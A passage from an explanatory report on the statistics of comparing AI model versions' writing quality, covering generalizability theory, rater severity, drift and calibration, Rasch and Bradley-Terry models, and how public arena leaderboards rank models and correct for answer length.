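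When the tester subtracts one version's score from the other's, everything that affects both answers equally disappears. A strict rater takes a point off both, and a hard prompt lowers both. The errors that remain are those that can favour one version. With v for version, p for prompt and r for rater, np prompts, nr raters and N ratings per version, the variance of the estimated difference is

**2[σ²(vp)/np + σ²(vr)/nr + σ²(sample)/np + σ²(e)/N]**

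The standard error is its square root. The factor of 2 is there because each of the two versions contributes its own error. The other terms are as follows:

- σ²(vp) is large if a version does unusually well on some prompts and badly on others.
- σ²(vr) is large if raters differ in their taste for a version, for instance because some of them dislike its mannerisms.
- σ²(sample) comes from the luck of the draw when a model that could give many answers to a prompt gives one of them.
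- σ²(e) is everything else, such as a rater's lapse of attention.

Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, give the equivalent result for psychology experiments. If every participant responds to every item under both conditions, the standard error of the difference includes variation only from the residual and from the participants' and items' interactions with the condition, not from their average levels.

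Consider an example with illustrative numbers. On a 5-point scale, let the components be .20 for version by prompt, .02 for version by rater, .15 for sampling and .40 for the residual. The tester can afford 200 ratings per version and has three ways to spend them. The middle columns give each term inside the brackets:

| Design | Version by prompt | Version by rater | Sampling | Residual | Standard error |
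|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 prompts, each read by 10 raters | .0100 | .0020 | .0075 | .0020 | .21 |
| 200 prompts, all read by one rater | .0010 | .0200 | .0008 | .0020 | .22 |
| 200 prompts split among 10 raters | .0010 | .0020 | .0008 | .0020 | .11 |

Splitting the prompts halves the standard error without adding any reading. Each of the ten raters still reads 40 answers, two for each of 20 prompts, as in the first design, but the raters no longer all read the same prompts. If the new version were really 0.3 points worse, the split design would show a statistically significant drop about 80% of the time, and each of the other designs about 30%.

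Adding raters without adding prompts, or prompts without raters, helps very little. With 20 prompts, even an unlimited number of raters would leave a standard error of .19. With one rater, an unlimited number of prompts would leave it at .20. The biggest difference from testing a pupil is that a model can answer 200 prompts in minutes, while a child can't write 200 essays. A tester therefore has little reason to make ten people read the same 20 answers.

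The most serious mistake is to treat the 200 differences between the two versions' scores as independent. That gives a standard error of about .09 in all three designs. This is only slightly too small for the split design, but less than half the true value for the others, so the tester would often report a regression that isn't there. The tester couldn't detect the problem from the single rater's data, because one person's scores don't show how much other people's tastes differ.

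Using the same raters for both versions is also essential. If rater severity has a variance of .10 and one person reads all the old answers while another reads all the new ones, the standard error in the single-rater design rises from .22 to about .50.

If a company cares only about its own 20 test prompts, the version-by-prompt term no longer counts as error, and the standard error of the first design falls from .21 to .15. But the company could then claim only that the new version is worse on those 20 prompts. To make a claim about users' requests, it must treat the prompts as a sample of those requests.

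If the company wants separate results for emails, stories and other genres, it can treat genre as fixed and calculate a difference for each one. That would answer the objection about averages, but each difference would be less precise. With 50 of the 200 prompts in each of four genres, and all ten raters reading some of each, the standard error within a genre would be about .18 instead of .11, if the variance components stayed the same.

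Real variance components would be better than invented ones, but data on successive versions of the same model are scarce. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) makes a useful distinction for collecting such data. It separates prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Models of similar overall accuracy tend to succeed on the same questions, so comparing them on shared questions can remove much of the data noise.

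A tester can separate the two kinds of noise in a writing test only if each version answers at least some prompts more than once. With a single answer per prompt, the tester can't tell whether a version is bad at poems or just happened to write a bad one. Brennan describes a similar problem in a few science studies, which tested students twice and found that a student's relative standing on a single task changed a good deal between occasions. Few researchers repeat tests in this way because it is expensive, but repeating them with a model is cheap. The extra answers also improve precision. If the ten raters in the first design each read a fresh answer to every prompt, the standard error falls from .21 to .17.

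*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) provides the nearest real figures. The choice of model accounted for 41% of the variance in the originality of answers, and the prompting strategy for 36%. The interaction between model and prompt accounted for 12%, and differences between answers from the same model to the same prompt for 11%. The last two are about equal, which roughly agrees with the illustrative values of .20 and .15. But the study compared different models rather than versions of one model, and originality is a different construct from good prose.

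### Where AI evaluations go wrong

The mistake about independence is common in AI testing. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, applied generalizability theory to tests of safety and political ideology in which language models scored the texts. The usual standard errors were 53 to 70% too small, largely because testers ignore the variation from the choice of judge model and the wording of its instructions. Adding more texts narrowed the stated margin of error without reducing those other sources of variation, so the true value fell outside that margin more often.

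Messing also used a D-study to plan how to spend a fixed budget on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. The plan added new questions first and, once those ran out, varied the wording of the prompt. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as this plan. With large budgets, the plan's error was about half that of asking every question once in a single wording. Evaluations of prose face the same budget problem. Messing recommends running a small pilot first to find where the variation lies. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, likewise recommends explicit statistical models that can split the variance of benchmark scores into its sources.

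### Human and AI raters of the same essays

Generalizability theory can also show whether AI raters are as consistent as human ones. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) examines essays for the AP Chinese exam, which American high-school students take for college credit. Thirty college students wrote four pieces each, two stories based on pictures and two replies to emails. Two experienced human raters and seven AI models scored all 120 on a scale from 0 to 6. The models received the scoring rules and sample answers for each task.

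With two tasks of each type and two raters, the generalizability coefficient was .81 for human raters and .71 for AI raters. The AI raters differed less from one another in average severity than the human raters did, but they disagreed more about which students had written well, particularly on individual essays. For emails, the residual component was .396 for the AI raters and .088 for the humans.

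The scores again generalized less well than the high agreement between raters suggested. For emails, the expected correlation between two human raters of the same task was .85, but the coefficient for generalizing from one task and one rater was .54. For AI raters, the figures were .65 and .29.

Song and colleagues also tried mixed panels. One human and two AI raters gave more reliable scores than three AI raters. But for emails, adding a second AI rater to a panel of one human and one AI made the scores less reliable, because it reduced the human's share of the average from a half to a third. A weighted average could have avoided this.

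The gap between .81 and .71 is weak evidence about AI raters today. The sample was small, and the models, which ranged from ChatGPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. The figure for AI also describes models drawn at random from a mixed group. A tester would normally choose the best one, which might do better than the group.

A single AI model that gives a text the same score every time can look more reliable than it is. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) shows this with simulated data, so its numbers illustrate the method and don't describe any real model. In the simulation, 120 learners of English each write a message to a professor asking for more time on an assignment. Three AI models score each message five times under each of four wordings of the scoring instructions, which makes 7,200 scores.

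When one model scored the messages repeatedly with the same wording of the instructions, its scores agreed at .93 (the median over the 12 combinations of model and wording). But the coefficient for generalizing from one such score to other suitable models and wordings was .74. Repeated runs can't reveal a preference that a model shows in every run. Scoring each message five times with the same model and wording raised the coefficient only to .78, whereas four scores from two models and two wordings raised it to .88.

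### Few raters, and consistent mistakes

Variance components are estimates, and they can be very imprecise when they come from only a few raters or prompts. In Kishore's simulation, the component for differences in severity between the three models was .077, with a 95% confidence interval from .020 to 4.136, so the data were compatible with anything from almost no difference in severity to a very large one. The interval for the four wordings ran from .016 to .996.

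The same problem affects the plan for comparing versions. Even with ten raters and no other noise, the true version-by-rater component could plausibly be anywhere from half to more than three times its estimate. If the estimate is .02, the standard error could range from .10 to .14 for the split design and from .16 to .38 for the single-rater design. Using many raters therefore also protects a tester who has misjudged how much raters differ. Generalizability theory describes how much raters vary as a group. To find out which rater is strict, assessors use other tools, such as the Rasch model.

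Reliability coefficients are also less useful for versions than for students, because they depend on how much the objects of measurement really differ. If the universe scores of a series of versions had a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the split design would have a generalizability coefficient of .98. If the standard deviation were 0.1, the coefficient would be .63, although the measurement would be just as precise. A company that replaces its model every few months may well be comparing nearly equal versions, so it should report the standard error of the difference.

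A tester can also get a small standard error by using a narrower range of prompts. If all 200 prompts ask for a polite email to a landlord, the gap between versions will hardly change from one prompt to the next, so the result will be very precise but will reveal little about stories or reports. Brennan calls the general problem the reliability–validity paradox, and advises against making a test more reliable by narrowing what it covers. The formula assumes that the prompts are a fair sample of the requests that matter, which a tester cannot check from the scores.

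Raters can also agree because they share a bias. Kishore built a preference for longer messages into all three simulated AI models but not into the human raters. The average AI score passed the usual tests of agreement with people, correlating at .88 with the average human score. But it rose by 0.23 points, relative to the human score, for each standard deviation of length, which was 9.5 words. Because the models shared the preference, the G-study counted it as a real difference between messages. If judges with this bias compared two versions of equal quality, and the new version's messages were 9.5 words shorter, the new version would appear 0.23 points worse. That is twice the standard error of the split design above, and adding prompts or more judges with the same bias would make the false regression look more certain.

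## How human raters differ and drift, and what calibration achieves

Experienced readers can disagree widely about the same piece of writing. In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, Diederich, French and Carlton (1961) asked 53 readers to grade 300 papers by college freshmen. The readers were English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives, and each applied their own standards. On a scale of nine grades, 94% of the papers received at least seven different grades, and none received fewer than five. The median correlation between two readers' grades was .31, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

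Averaging grades over several readers makes them more reliable. If every pair of readers had a correlation of .31, the average grade from nine readers would have a reliability of 9 × .31 / (1 + 8 × .31), or .80. But that average would blend several ideas of good writing. More than half of the variation in grades was random or peculiar to one reader. The rest showed a good deal of agreement about which papers were better, along with five "schools of thought". Diederich and colleagues identified these by factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for readers whose grades rise and fall together. One school cared most about ideas. The others put more weight on organisation, on grammar and spelling, on word choice, or on "flavor", meaning the style and personality of the writing.

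The users who judge a new version of ChatGPT are also untrained, and they read for different things. A user who reads for ideas may find the new version better while one who reads for flavour finds it worse, even if both read carefully.

### Severity, central tendency, halo and order

Some disagreements follow a pattern, which assessors call a rater effect. The simplest is severity, or how strictly a rater scores. *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory* (Park, 2011) describes a 1990 study by Lunz, Wright and Linacre in which 18 raters scored 217 candidates' work on 15 microscope slides. Some raters were much stricter than others, but each was about equally strict from slide to slide. Severity can also vary with a rater's academic field. *Investigating the quality of a high-stakes EFL writing assessment procedure* (Sarı, 2024) reports that when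 Weigle, Boldt and Valsecchi (2003) asked instructors from different departments to judge writing by students of English as a second language, those from English departments were the strictest and those from history the most lenient.

Central tendency is raters' reluctance to use the ends of the scale. Leckie and Baird (2011), in *Rater effects on essay scoring*, found it among the raters of England's 2008 national writing test for 14-year-olds. In a comparison of model versions, it would make a real decline look smaller. If raters compress their marks into half the range, a drop of 0.6 points looks like 0.3.

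A halo effect occurs when an overall impression, or one striking feature, influences judgments of everything else. Chase (1986) found that handwriting, the writer's race and gender, and the reader's expectations of the writer all affected essay scores. AI text has no handwriting, but neat headings might have a similar effect. Knowing which model wrote the answer might too, but testers can prevent this by hiding the model's name.

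What raters have just read also influences their scores. Hughes and Keeling (1984) had 156 first-year college students score essays by high-school pupils, and an essay tended to get a higher mark when it followed a poor one. Giving the raters model essays to refer to did not remove the effect. A tester who always shows the old version's answer before the new one's could make the new version look better or worse than it is. Randomising the order spreads the effect over both versions.

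### The many-facet Rasch model

If one text gets a 3 from a harsh rater and another gets a 4 from a lenient one, the texts may be equally good. The many-facet Rasch model estimates how good each text is after allowing for who read it. It extends a model that the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch devised for questions with right and wrong answers. Huebner and Skar (2021), in *Conditional Standard Error of Measurement*, give the simple version as

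**log(P / (1 − P)) = B − D**

where P is the probability that a student answers correctly, B is the student's ability and D is the question's difficulty. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, and its unit is the logit. If ability equals difficulty, the student has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If ability is one logit higher, the chance is 73%.

A writing score can take more than two values, so the extended model compares each score k with the one just below it:

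**log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = B − D − E − C − F(k)**

- B is the writer's ability or, for AI output, the quality of the text.
- D is the difficulty of the task.
- E is the difficulty of the criterion, since a high mark for originality may be harder to get than one for spelling.
- C is the severity of the rater.
- F(k) is the threshold for score k, the point at which k and k − 1 are equally likely when everything else is zero.

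Suppose two raters use a scale of 1 (poor), 2 (fair), 3 (good) and 4 (excellent), with thresholds at −2, 0 and 2 logits. Each reads a different text, and both texts have a quality of 1. The task and the criterion are of average difficulty, so D and E are zero. The lenient rater has a severity of −1 and the harsh rater a severity of +1. For the lenient rater, the log-odds of "excellent" over "good" are 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so the two marks are equally likely. For the harsh rater they are 1 − 1 − 2 = −2, so "good" is about seven times as likely as "excellent". Working through every step of the scale gives these probabilities:

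| Rater | Poor | Fair | Good | Excellent | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.1% | 6.3% | 46.8% | 46.8% | 3.4 |
| Harsh | 6.0% | 44.0% | 44.0% | 6.0% | 2.5 |

The raw scores make one text look almost a full point worse than the other, although they are equally good. Adding 0.9 to all the harsh rater's marks would overcorrect those for texts with a quality of 3. The two raters would give these texts average scores of 3.9 and 3.4, a gap of only half a point, because the lenient rater has little room left at the top of the scale. The Rasch model allows for this by making the correction in logits.

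In practice, nobody knows the raters' severity in advance, so a computer program estimates it together with the quality of the texts. This works only if the raters have read some of the same texts or are linked through other raters who share texts with them. If one rater reads all the old version's answers and another reads all the new version's, lower scores for the new version could mean that its texts are one logit worse or that its rater is one logit stricter. The expected scores are the same in both cases, because the formula uses only the difference B − C.

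When scores fit the model, a text's estimated quality doesn't depend on which raters read it, according to the Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009). But the basic model assumes that a rater is equally strict with every text. A rater who dislikes one version's mannerisms breaks that assumption, as does one who judges style when the others judge grammar. Such a rater may be using different criteria rather than being severe. Fit statistics can help identify these cases by comparing actual scores with the model's predictions. Values well above 1 mean that a rater's scores are less predictable than they should be under the model. A tester should then look at the texts with unexpected scores before dismissing the rater as careless.

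### Drift within and between scoring sessions

Severity is harder to correct for when it changes over time. Congdon and McQueen (2000) studied 16 raters who scored the work of 8,285 elementary-school pupils over seven days. They fitted the many-facet Rasch model separately to each day's scores and, as Park reports, found significant day-to-day changes in individual raters' severity. A correction based on one day's scores may therefore be wrong a few days later.

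Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, estimated raters' severity in five successive periods as they scored an essay for California's Golden State Examination. The raters drifted towards the average, with harsh ones becoming more lenient and lenient ones harsher. Some of this movement may be regression to the mean, since an extreme estimate is often partly due to chance and the next one tends to be closer to the average. Hoskens and Wilson also gave feedback on severity to the leaders of some groups, who passed it on to their raters. They found no clear benefit over a control condition, and thought this was because the leaders had not kept the two conditions separate.

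Raters can also drift without becoming more severe or more lenient. Myford and Wolfe (2009), in *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, examined scores from the 2002 Advanced Placement (AP) exam in English literature. As scoring went on, some raters' accuracy changed significantly, and others began to use the scale's categories differently. Either change can happen without affecting a rater's average score, so a supervisor who checks only averages could miss both.

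Leckie and Baird found no significant drift in one direction among the English raters as a group, but individual raters' severity was unstable over time. The difference between group drift and individual drift matters when comparing model versions. Suppose ten people rate the old version in spring and the new one in autumn, and each person's severity changes independently, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The changes largely cancel, adding a standard error of 0.3/√10, or about 0.09 points, to the comparison. But if all ten become 0.3 points stricter, the new version appears 0.3 points worse than it is, and adding more raters with the same tendency wouldn't reduce that error.

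Testers can protect a single round of scoring against both kinds of drift by mixing the two versions' answers in random order, so that raters who have become stricter by Friday are equally strict with both versions. When the rounds are months apart, testers can do this only if they saved the old answers and have raters score them again, mixed in with the new ones.

Adjustments for rater severity can also fail over long intervals. Harik, Clauser and colleagues (2009), in *An Examination of Rater Drift Within a Generalizability Theory Framework*, studied such adjustments in an American test of doctors' clinical skills. According to Park's review, the adjustments worked within a month or two, but after five or six months they were ineffective or even made the scores less accurate. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) followed the raters of a national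 English exam from 2002 to 2014 and reports that individual raters were unstable, so one year's estimates predicted the next year's poorly.

The effect on final scores can still be very small. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* describes a study of a school testing programme in which essay raters became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The cumulative effect was less than one point on scales that spanned 432 to 582 points. The company scores tests commercially, so it has an interest in this result, but the study appeared in an academic journal and the result is plausible for a programme with professional raters. Those raters also read a steady supply of pupils' essays, whereas people who rate AI text may read more of it outside work, which could change their standards faster.

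### Calibration and what training changes

Testing organisations try to prevent these problems through calibration, which brings raters to a common standard and keeps them there. They start with a rubric, a written description of what earns each score. In OpenAI's rubric for the coherence of summaries, for example, a summary scores 1 if it is "impossible to understand", 4 if it has mistakes or confusing phrasing that make it a bit hard to follow, and 7 if it is perfectly clear. Such descriptions leave room for interpretation, so trainers add benchmark papers, which are real texts whose scores experts have agreed on. Trainees score practice papers, discuss their differences and then take a qualifying test on papers whose scores they haven't seen.

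Supervisors can keep checking raters after scoring begins by slipping papers that experts have already scored into each rater's ordinary work. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* explains that a rater whose scores stray too far from the experts' may need retraining, have their work rescored or lose the job. The GRE, an American test for admission to graduate school, likewise uses calibration to control drift during and between scoring periods (Wendler, Glazer and Cline, 2019, *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test*).

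Check papers reveal shared drift more easily than individual drift. Suppose a rater's scores differ from the experts' scores with a standard deviation of one point. After 20 check papers, the estimate of that rater's severity has a standard error of 0.22, so a drift of 0.3 could easily go unnoticed. If ten raters each score a different set of 20, the standard error of the panel's average severity is 0.07, and a shared drift of 0.3 would be obvious.

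Training makes raters more consistent with themselves but doesn't make them equally strict. In *Using FACETS to Model Rater Training Effects* (1998), the language-testing researcher Sara Weigle compared eight experienced and eight inexperienced raters of English compositions before and after training. Before training, the inexperienced raters were harsher and less consistent. Training narrowed the gap and made most raters more consistent, but significant differences in severity remained. Later findings are broadly similar. Sarı reports that Attali (2020) found that inexperienced raters' scores resembled those of experienced raters after initial training but varied more.

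Repeated training doesn't remove the differences either. Lumley and McNamara (1995) examined ratings from an English test for health professionals on three occasions, two of them training sessions. Raters still differed so much in severity that the researchers recommended estimating it again each time the test was given. *Two methods for the practical analysis of rating data* (2003) similarly concludes from other studies that strong rater effects can survive strict quality control. Calibration and statistical correction therefore work best together, because training makes each rater predictable and the Rasch model can then adjust for the remaining differences in severity.

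### Whether agreement narrows the construct

Critics of calibration object that it produces agreement by teaching raters to ignore part of what makes writing good. A reader from the flavour school who has to follow a rubric about grammar and organisation will agree more with other raters, but that reader's scores will no longer reflect their judgment of flavour. This is the reliability–validity paradox that Brennan described.

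Defenders have a good answer to part of this. More than half of the variation in the Diederich study was random or peculiar to one reader, and losing much of that would do little harm. Raters also don't have to agree completely, because a statistical model can correct for differences in severity if each rater is self-consistent (Lumley, Congdon and Linacre, 1999, *Rater Variability*). Trainers can therefore aim for consistency and leave some differences of opinion alone. They can also write separate scales for ideas, organisation and flavour, so that raters don't have to combine everything into one number.

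But neither answer helps when a rubric leaves out something readers care about. Suppose 60% of a model's users care mainly about clarity and 40% mainly about flavour, and a new version scores 0.2 points higher on clarity but 0.5 points lower on flavour. A panel trained to score only clarity would report an improvement of 0.2 points. The average user would see a loss of 0.08 points (0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.5), and the 40% who care mainly about flavour would see a loss of 0.5. The panel's result would be correct for clarity, but the company would be wrong to conclude from it that the complaints were mistaken.

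How much to train raters depends on what a tester wants to show. Trained raters are suited to judging whether a new version writes less clearly, because clarity can be defined fairly precisely. Testing whether users like the prose less requires a sample of untrained users, whose disagreements are part of the result. A tester with enough money could use both groups, and ask the untrained readers to explain their scores to find out what the rubric is missing.

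### The people who rate AI text

Testing companies have large pools of raters, many of whom do the work for years. AI developers often recruit raters through crowdsourcing sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, or hire specialists for short projects. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) point out in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* that AI developers may have fewer raters, who may also be less well trained and less motivated, so a few unusual raters can change the outcome.

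They tested this on ratings from a 2020 OpenAI study of news summaries. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries from 19 sources, mostly AI models but also human writers and a method that copied the article's first three sentences. The raters marked each summary from 1 to 7 for coverage, factual accuracy, coherence (how easily it reads on its own) and overall quality. For 371 summaries with at least two raters, agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect ranged from .31 for coherence, the closest of the four to prose quality, to .50 for accuracy. These figures are low partly because raters gave so many sevens that they would often have agreed by chance.

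The scores for the four qualities also tended to rise and fall together, with an average internal consistency of .85 out of a maximum of 1. Raters may have let their impression of one quality affect their scores for the others (a halo effect), or good summaries may be good in most respects. The data can't distinguish these explanations, but a tester could do so by having different people rate each quality.

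Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish then applied a many-facet Rasch model that gave each rater separate thresholds, which lets it correct for central tendency as well as severity. A rater who avoids the extremes has widely spaced thresholds, since a text must be extremely good to get the top mark. Rater 10, one of the 15, was harsh and also gave unusually many middle scores. In the raw scores, a model called T5 ranked first among the AI systems, ahead of the human-written summaries but behind the copied opening sentences. After the correction, two models that OpenAI had trained on human preferences ranked above both T5 and the human-written summaries.

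Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that some systems had looked strong only because lenient raters scored them. That is possible, but most raters scored all 19 summaries of any article they worked on, so harsh and lenient raters should have affected the systems about equally, which makes a large change in the ranking surprising. The change may instead have arisen because the model had to be fitted separately for each system, since a single model covering all of them could not be estimated. Separate fits may not share a zero point, and some raters had scored only a few of a given system's summaries, so those raters' estimated thresholds are unreliable. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their work a proof of concept, and it shows that the choice of correction can determine which system ranks first. To find out whether the corrected ranking is better, someone would have to check whether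 it predicts a new panel's scores.

Unreliable human scores are also a problem when developers use them to check an automatic rater. In *All that Glitters*, Hardy studied ratings of classroom teaching and found that the usual measures can hide both how poor the human labels are and how good the models are.

Expert and crowd raters can disagree about AI prose even when both groups take care. Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, had crowd workers and English teachers rate stories by people and by a language model. Even after strict screening, the crowd workers' scores didn't separate the two kinds of story, while the teachers' did. The workers did better when they saw a human story beside the model's, which suggests that they had struggled partly because they lacked a reference point of the kind benchmark texts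 are meant to supply.

The models in that study are long out of date, but experts and other readers also disagreed about newer ones. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, asked trained writers and lay readers to compare passages in the style of well-known authors without knowing who or what had written them. When the AI models worked only from prompts, the experts strongly preferred the human passages, while the lay readers were mixed. After the researchers trained ChatGPT on an author's complete works, both groups moved towards the AI text, and the experts now preferred it. The gap between the groups therefore depends on the text, so a tester can't measure it once and subtract it from every later comparison. A company that replaces its crowd workers with professional writers between two versions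 should have both groups rate both versions before it reports a decline.

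## Comparing two versions side by side

When a reader chooses between two texts, the reader's severity doesn't affect the choice, so nobody has to estimate it. A strict teacher might give two letters 4 and 5 out of ten and a lenient one might give them 7 and 8, but both would pick the second letter as clearer. In the Rasch model, the log-odds of preferring text A to text B depend on (quality of A − severity) − (quality of B − severity), so severity cancels. A reader who has become stricter since last month therefore makes the same choice as before. If both texts answer the same prompt, its difficulty cancels too.

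Comparing two versions side by side doesn't remove biases that favour one of the texts. A reader who likes short sentences will keep choosing the terser version. Readers may mistake a longer answer for a more thorough one, or prefer whichever they read first. They may also favour a familiar style, and regular users can recognise a model's habits even when its name is hidden.

### From choices to ratings

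The American psychologist L. L. Thurstone turned such choices into measurements in 1927. In his model, a text makes a slightly different impression each time someone reads it. The impressions follow a normal distribution around the text's true quality, μ, and the reader picks the text that makes the better impression at that moment. In the simplest version, every text's impressions have the same standard deviation, σ, and are independent:

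**P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μA − μB) / (σ√2))**

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a distance into a probability. If readers choose A 55% of the time, the gap in quality is about 0.18σ, much less than the usual variation in a single reader's impression.

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a similar model in 1952 that is easier to calculate. Each text or model has a positive strength p, and

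**P(A preferred to B) = pA / (pA + pB)**

AI leaderboards usually report these strengths on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players. On that scale, a win rate of P corresponds to a rating gap of 400 × log₁₀(P / (1 − P)), so a 55% win rate corresponds to a gap of about 35 points.

| Share of votes for A | Rating gap |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 51% | 7 |
| 55% | 35 |
| 60% | 70 |
| 64% | 100 |
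| 75% | 191 |

Detecting a small difference between two versions takes many votes. A tester needs about 785 independent votes for an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55%, and nearly 12,000 for the same chance of detecting a gap of nine Elo points, which is a win rate of about 51.3%.

### Comparative judgement in schools

Some assessment researchers want to replace marking with comparative judgement, in which examiners repeatedly decide which of two essays is better and a statistical model turns their decisions into a scale. Pollitt (2012), in *Comparative judgement for assessment*, argued that this restores the holistic evaluation that examiners presumably used before marking became common about two centuries ago. He favoured an adaptive version, in which a computer uses earlier results to pair essays of similar quality. Comparing an excellent essay with a terrible one adds little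 information, so adaptive pairing should need fewer judgements.

Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order*, had 23 teachers and examiners judge 564 geography essays and obtained a reliability of .97. But Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can inflate this statistic so much that even random data could give a reliability above .8.

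Suppose all the essays are equally good and the judges pick winners by tossing coins. Some essays will win their first few comparisons by luck, and the computer will then pair these mostly with one another. They will win about half of those comparisons, as good essays would against good opponents, so they will stay near the top. Random pairing would also match them with low-ranked essays, and losing half of those comparisons would lower their rank.

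Benton and Gallacher, in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, compared adaptive and random pairing on 150 English essays from the GCSE, the exam that pupils in England take at 16. The reported reliability was .97 for adaptive pairing and .72 for random pairing. Yet the scores from random pairing agreed better with the pupils' results in other English assessments, so the higher figure can't be trusted on its own.

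Benton and Gallacher also tested whether putting two essays side by side improves judgement. Seventeen examiners had marked every essay in the ordinary way. Benton and Gallacher turned those marks into artificial comparisons, counting whichever essay an examiner had marked higher as the winner, and analysed them like real ones. The resulting scores predicted the pupils' other results about as well as scores from real comparisons did. They concluded that comparative judgement works because it collects many judgements of each essay and its statistical model removes differences in examiners' severity. In their data, comparative judgement took about as much time as marking every essay three times but predicted other results only as well as marking every essay twice.

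This is one study of one kind of essay, and its judges were experienced markers. It suggests that a tester with trained raters loses little by having them score each version's answers separately, then subtracting one version's scores from the other's. Asking readers to choose the better of two answers makes more sense when they are ordinary users, who don't share an idea of what a 6 out of 10 means.

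### How a public arena ranks models

The best-known collection of such choices by ordinary users comes from Arena, a website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena.

According to Arena's *FAQ*, a visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The models' names appear only after the vote, and votes cast with the names showing don't count towards the ranking. Anyone can vote, as often as they like. Arena earns money by selling evaluations to businesses, including the developers whose models it ranks.

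Arena fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes, so two models can have ratings on the same scale even if no voter has compared them directly. It also publishes rankings for categories such as creative writing. LMArena's *Re-introducing Vision Arena Categories* explains that a category ranking uses the same method as the overall ranking but includes only the conversations tagged with that category.

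On November 22, 2026, Arena (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first for creative writing with 1,525 points, four ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A four-point lead implies that Fable would win 50.6% of the time against Gemini. The previous version, Fable 5.1, had 1,492 points at the same effort setting. The 33-point gap implies that the newer version would win nearly 55% of the time, which fits Anthropic's report of clearer communication, although creative writing and clarity are different constructs. In another Claude series, Opus 4.7 was nine points below Opus 4.6. That gap implies that readers would choose the older version 51.3% of the time, but it could easily be noise.

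The same ranking gives some support to the complaints about GPT-5.2. GPT-4.5 ranked 71st, GPT-5.1 at high reasoning effort ranked 83rd, and GPT-5.2 at high effort ranked 145th. GPT-5 at high effort ranked even lower, at 163rd, so the decline from GPT-4.5 wasn't steady. The ranking is based on blind votes by many people, so it is better evidence than Altman's remark. But ranks don't show how large the gaps are, and people judged these models at different times and on different prompts.

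### The correction for length and formatting

Arena voters tend to choose longer answers. In August 2024, LMSYS, the research group that then ran the arena, added measures of length and formatting to its model. According to LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the new formula was, in effect:

**log-odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + 0.249 × length difference + smaller terms for lists, headings and bold type**

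LMSYS calculated the length difference as (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B), then normalised it. Dividing by the total makes 20 extra words matter more in a short answer than in a long one. Length mattered far more than lists, headings or bold type, whose coefficients were between .019 and .031.

If one normalised unit is a standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer would beat an equally strong rival 56% of the time, which is equivalent to a lead of 43 rating points. A new version could therefore seem much better or worse only because its answers changed in length.

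The correction moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th place overall and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. LMSYS acknowledged that its analysis was observational. Longer answers may win partly because they contain more of what people need, in which case the correction takes away some deserved credit. Benton and Gallacher found, by contrast, that their examiners gave very short essays lower scores but scored very long ones no higher than those of average length.

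Arena's *Sentiment Control* applied a similar analysis to emojis and tone, using a language model to classify the tone of each answer. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Neutral answers lost to answers of every other tone except mildly negative. This analysis is also observational, so cheerful answers may have won partly because they were better in other ways.

Correcting ratings for length and formatting can hide a fault in the writing. If a new version adds needless headings and padding to simple answers, its users have a legitimate complaint, but the corrected rating is meant to exclude those features, and the uncorrected rating may be higher because of them. A tester should report both ratings and ask readers directly whether the length and layout suited the request.

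### The dispute over private testing

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on two million contests and 243 models, and accused the arena of favouring large companies. Meta had tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4, and companies could choose which results to make public. If a company tests many equally good variants and publishes the highest score, that score will usually be inflated by chance.

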